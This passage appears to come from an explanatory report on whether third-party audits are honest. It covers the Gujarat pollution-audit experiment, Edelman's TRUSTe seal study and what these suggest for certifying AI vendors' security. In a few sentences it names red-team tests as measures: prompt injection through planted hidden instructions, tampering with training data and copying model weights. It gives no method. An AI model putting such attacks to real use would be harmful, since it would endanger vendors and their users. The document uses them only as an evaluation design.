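Researchers can avoid the self-selection problem by assigning companies at random, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit of their emissions.

As in most security schemes, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification over a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

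The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *back-checks*.
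- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks put the share at 41%. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

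The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported compliance less often at the plants in the new system. So the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner wastewater. Part of that difference came from a few extreme polluters under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

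The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, which makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without random assignment, for example, a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor even if someone else paid the fee.

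### What could carry over to AI security

Assigning assessors and paying them from a central fund would be the easiest parts to copy, since neither requires measuring security. HITRUST already approves assessors and collects money from the companies they assess. It could also collect the assessors' fees and choose which assessor each company uses.

Assessors couldn't be assigned entirely at random, because someone who has never tested a model shouldn't be assigned to assess an AI agent. Assignments might also need to last several years, because an AI company's systems take time to learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial audits, where a new auditor has to learn the client's books. For frontier developers, there may be so few qualified auditors that a random draw would keep selecting the same ones.

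Back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second engineer could sample the same pipe and compare the two readings. Some security controls allow something similar. Suppose the first assessor reports that four people can change Tarnbrook's training data. Ten days later, a second assessor exports the account list and finds nine accounts with that access, all of them months old. The first assessor was wrong, whether through carelessness or dishonesty. Security can even be easier to check than pollution in this respect, because an intact log records earlier conditions, while a new chimney sample measures only current emissions.

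Resistance to prompt injection has no such fixed reading. Two honest testers may try different attacks and get different results. A back-checker could repeat the first tester's attacks, but the vendor may have replaced the model by then, and even the same model can respond differently to the same input. Back-checks would therefore work best for settings, access lists and approval records, and less well for judgements about whether a defence is good enough.

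HITRUST's central review only partly substitutes for a back-check like those in Gujarat, because its analysts normally reread the evidence that the assessor uploaded. In a back-check, someone else would go to the company and collect new evidence. They wouldn't have to recheck everything. If they rechecked a random 20% of results, and ten results had been falsified, they would have about an 89% chance of checking at least one of the ten.

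Paying assessors for accuracy requires a reliable second measurement, so it would have the same limits as back-checks. It might also lead assessors to focus on controls that are easy to recheck and neglect the harder ones.

Honest reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, but an AI vendor's customer often sees only a letter saying the vendor passed. If assessors scored Tarnbrook more truthfully and it still passed, it would have little new reason to fix its weakest control unless the insurer saw the score and was willing to refuse to do business with it.

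### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites with and without seals. The data came from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites, gave each sign-up form its own email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the sites' downloads to look for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

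| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts. A test email address given to the site received 485 emails a week.

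Edelman explains this by *adverse selection*, in which the sellers with the most to hide are keenest to take part. A site that makes money from junk mail can gain much more from the respectability of a seal than an honest, well-known shop can. Thorough checks would reject such sites or deter them from applying, but TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and had required no changes in response to 3,416 complaints.

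A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. Many visitors evidently didn't know this, and sites kept paying for the seal.

The share of TRUSTe-certified sites that were untrustworthy rose over time. None of the 28 sites certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, but it is consistent with respectable companies giving a seal its reputation and less respectable ones then buying it.

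A weakness of the study is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules were mostly about privacy policies, so a site could flood its users with email and still follow the rules. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Complex sites could also fail automated tests more often because they have more features, but TRUSTe's sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

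BBBOnLine's seal did better, perhaps because applicants first had to join a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. The numbers are too small to be sure, since a random group of 287 ordinary sites would have three or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time. The stricter checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

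Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a shorter account of the study, blames the way certifiers were paid, because they earned a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. HITRUST's incentives are somewhat better, because companies buy their report credits before they know the result. But a scheme owner that fails too many applicants may still attract fewer the next year.

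Selection can therefore bias the results in either direction. A demanding, expensive certificate tends to attract companies that were already secure, which makes it look more effective than it is. A cheap, easy one may instead attract companies that lack a good reputation of their own. Among the AI schemes, this seems more likely with a self-assessment badge that vendors can retry until they pass than with a full HITRUST assessment, though nobody seems to have measured it.

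### A study that would settle the question for AI

A good study would use random assignment, as the Gujarat experiment did, and test every vendor in the same way, regardless of its certificate. A scheme owner could recruit AI vendors that were about to apply and randomly divide them into three groups. Vendors in the first group would only describe their own security, those in the second would choose and pay an assessor as usual, and those in the third would be assigned an assessor who was paid from a central fund and subject to back-checks.

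A separate team, not told which group each vendor was in, would then examine every vendor twice. Just after the reports came out, it would check a sample of the claims against the vendor's systems to see which reports were accurate. Nine months later, without warning, it would attack the systems by planting hidden instructions, trying to alter training data and trying to copy model weights, to see whether accurate reports had led to better security.

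Breaches alone would be a poor measure, because serious ones are rare. If 4% of self-attesting vendors had a serious breach each year and outside verification halved that to 2%, a study would need about 1,100 vendors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the study instead measured whether a planned attack succeeded, and verification cut the success rate from 40% to 20%, about 80 vendors in each group would be enough.

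A scheme owner would have to agree to all this and risk an embarrassing result. The Gujarat regulator did, even though the study showed that its audit system was unreliable. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, which helped fund the research, lists the regulator's involvement from the start among the reasons the findings were taken up. HITRUST, the Cloud Security Alliance or AIUC could start smaller by sending a second assessor to a random fifth of their AI clients and publishing how often the two assessors disagreed.

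There are too few frontier developers for an experiment of this kind. An auditor could still test a random sample of a developer's own security claims and publish the share that held up, without revealing the details. If 45 of 50 claims about the protection of model weights held up, readers would know roughly how far to trust the untested ones.
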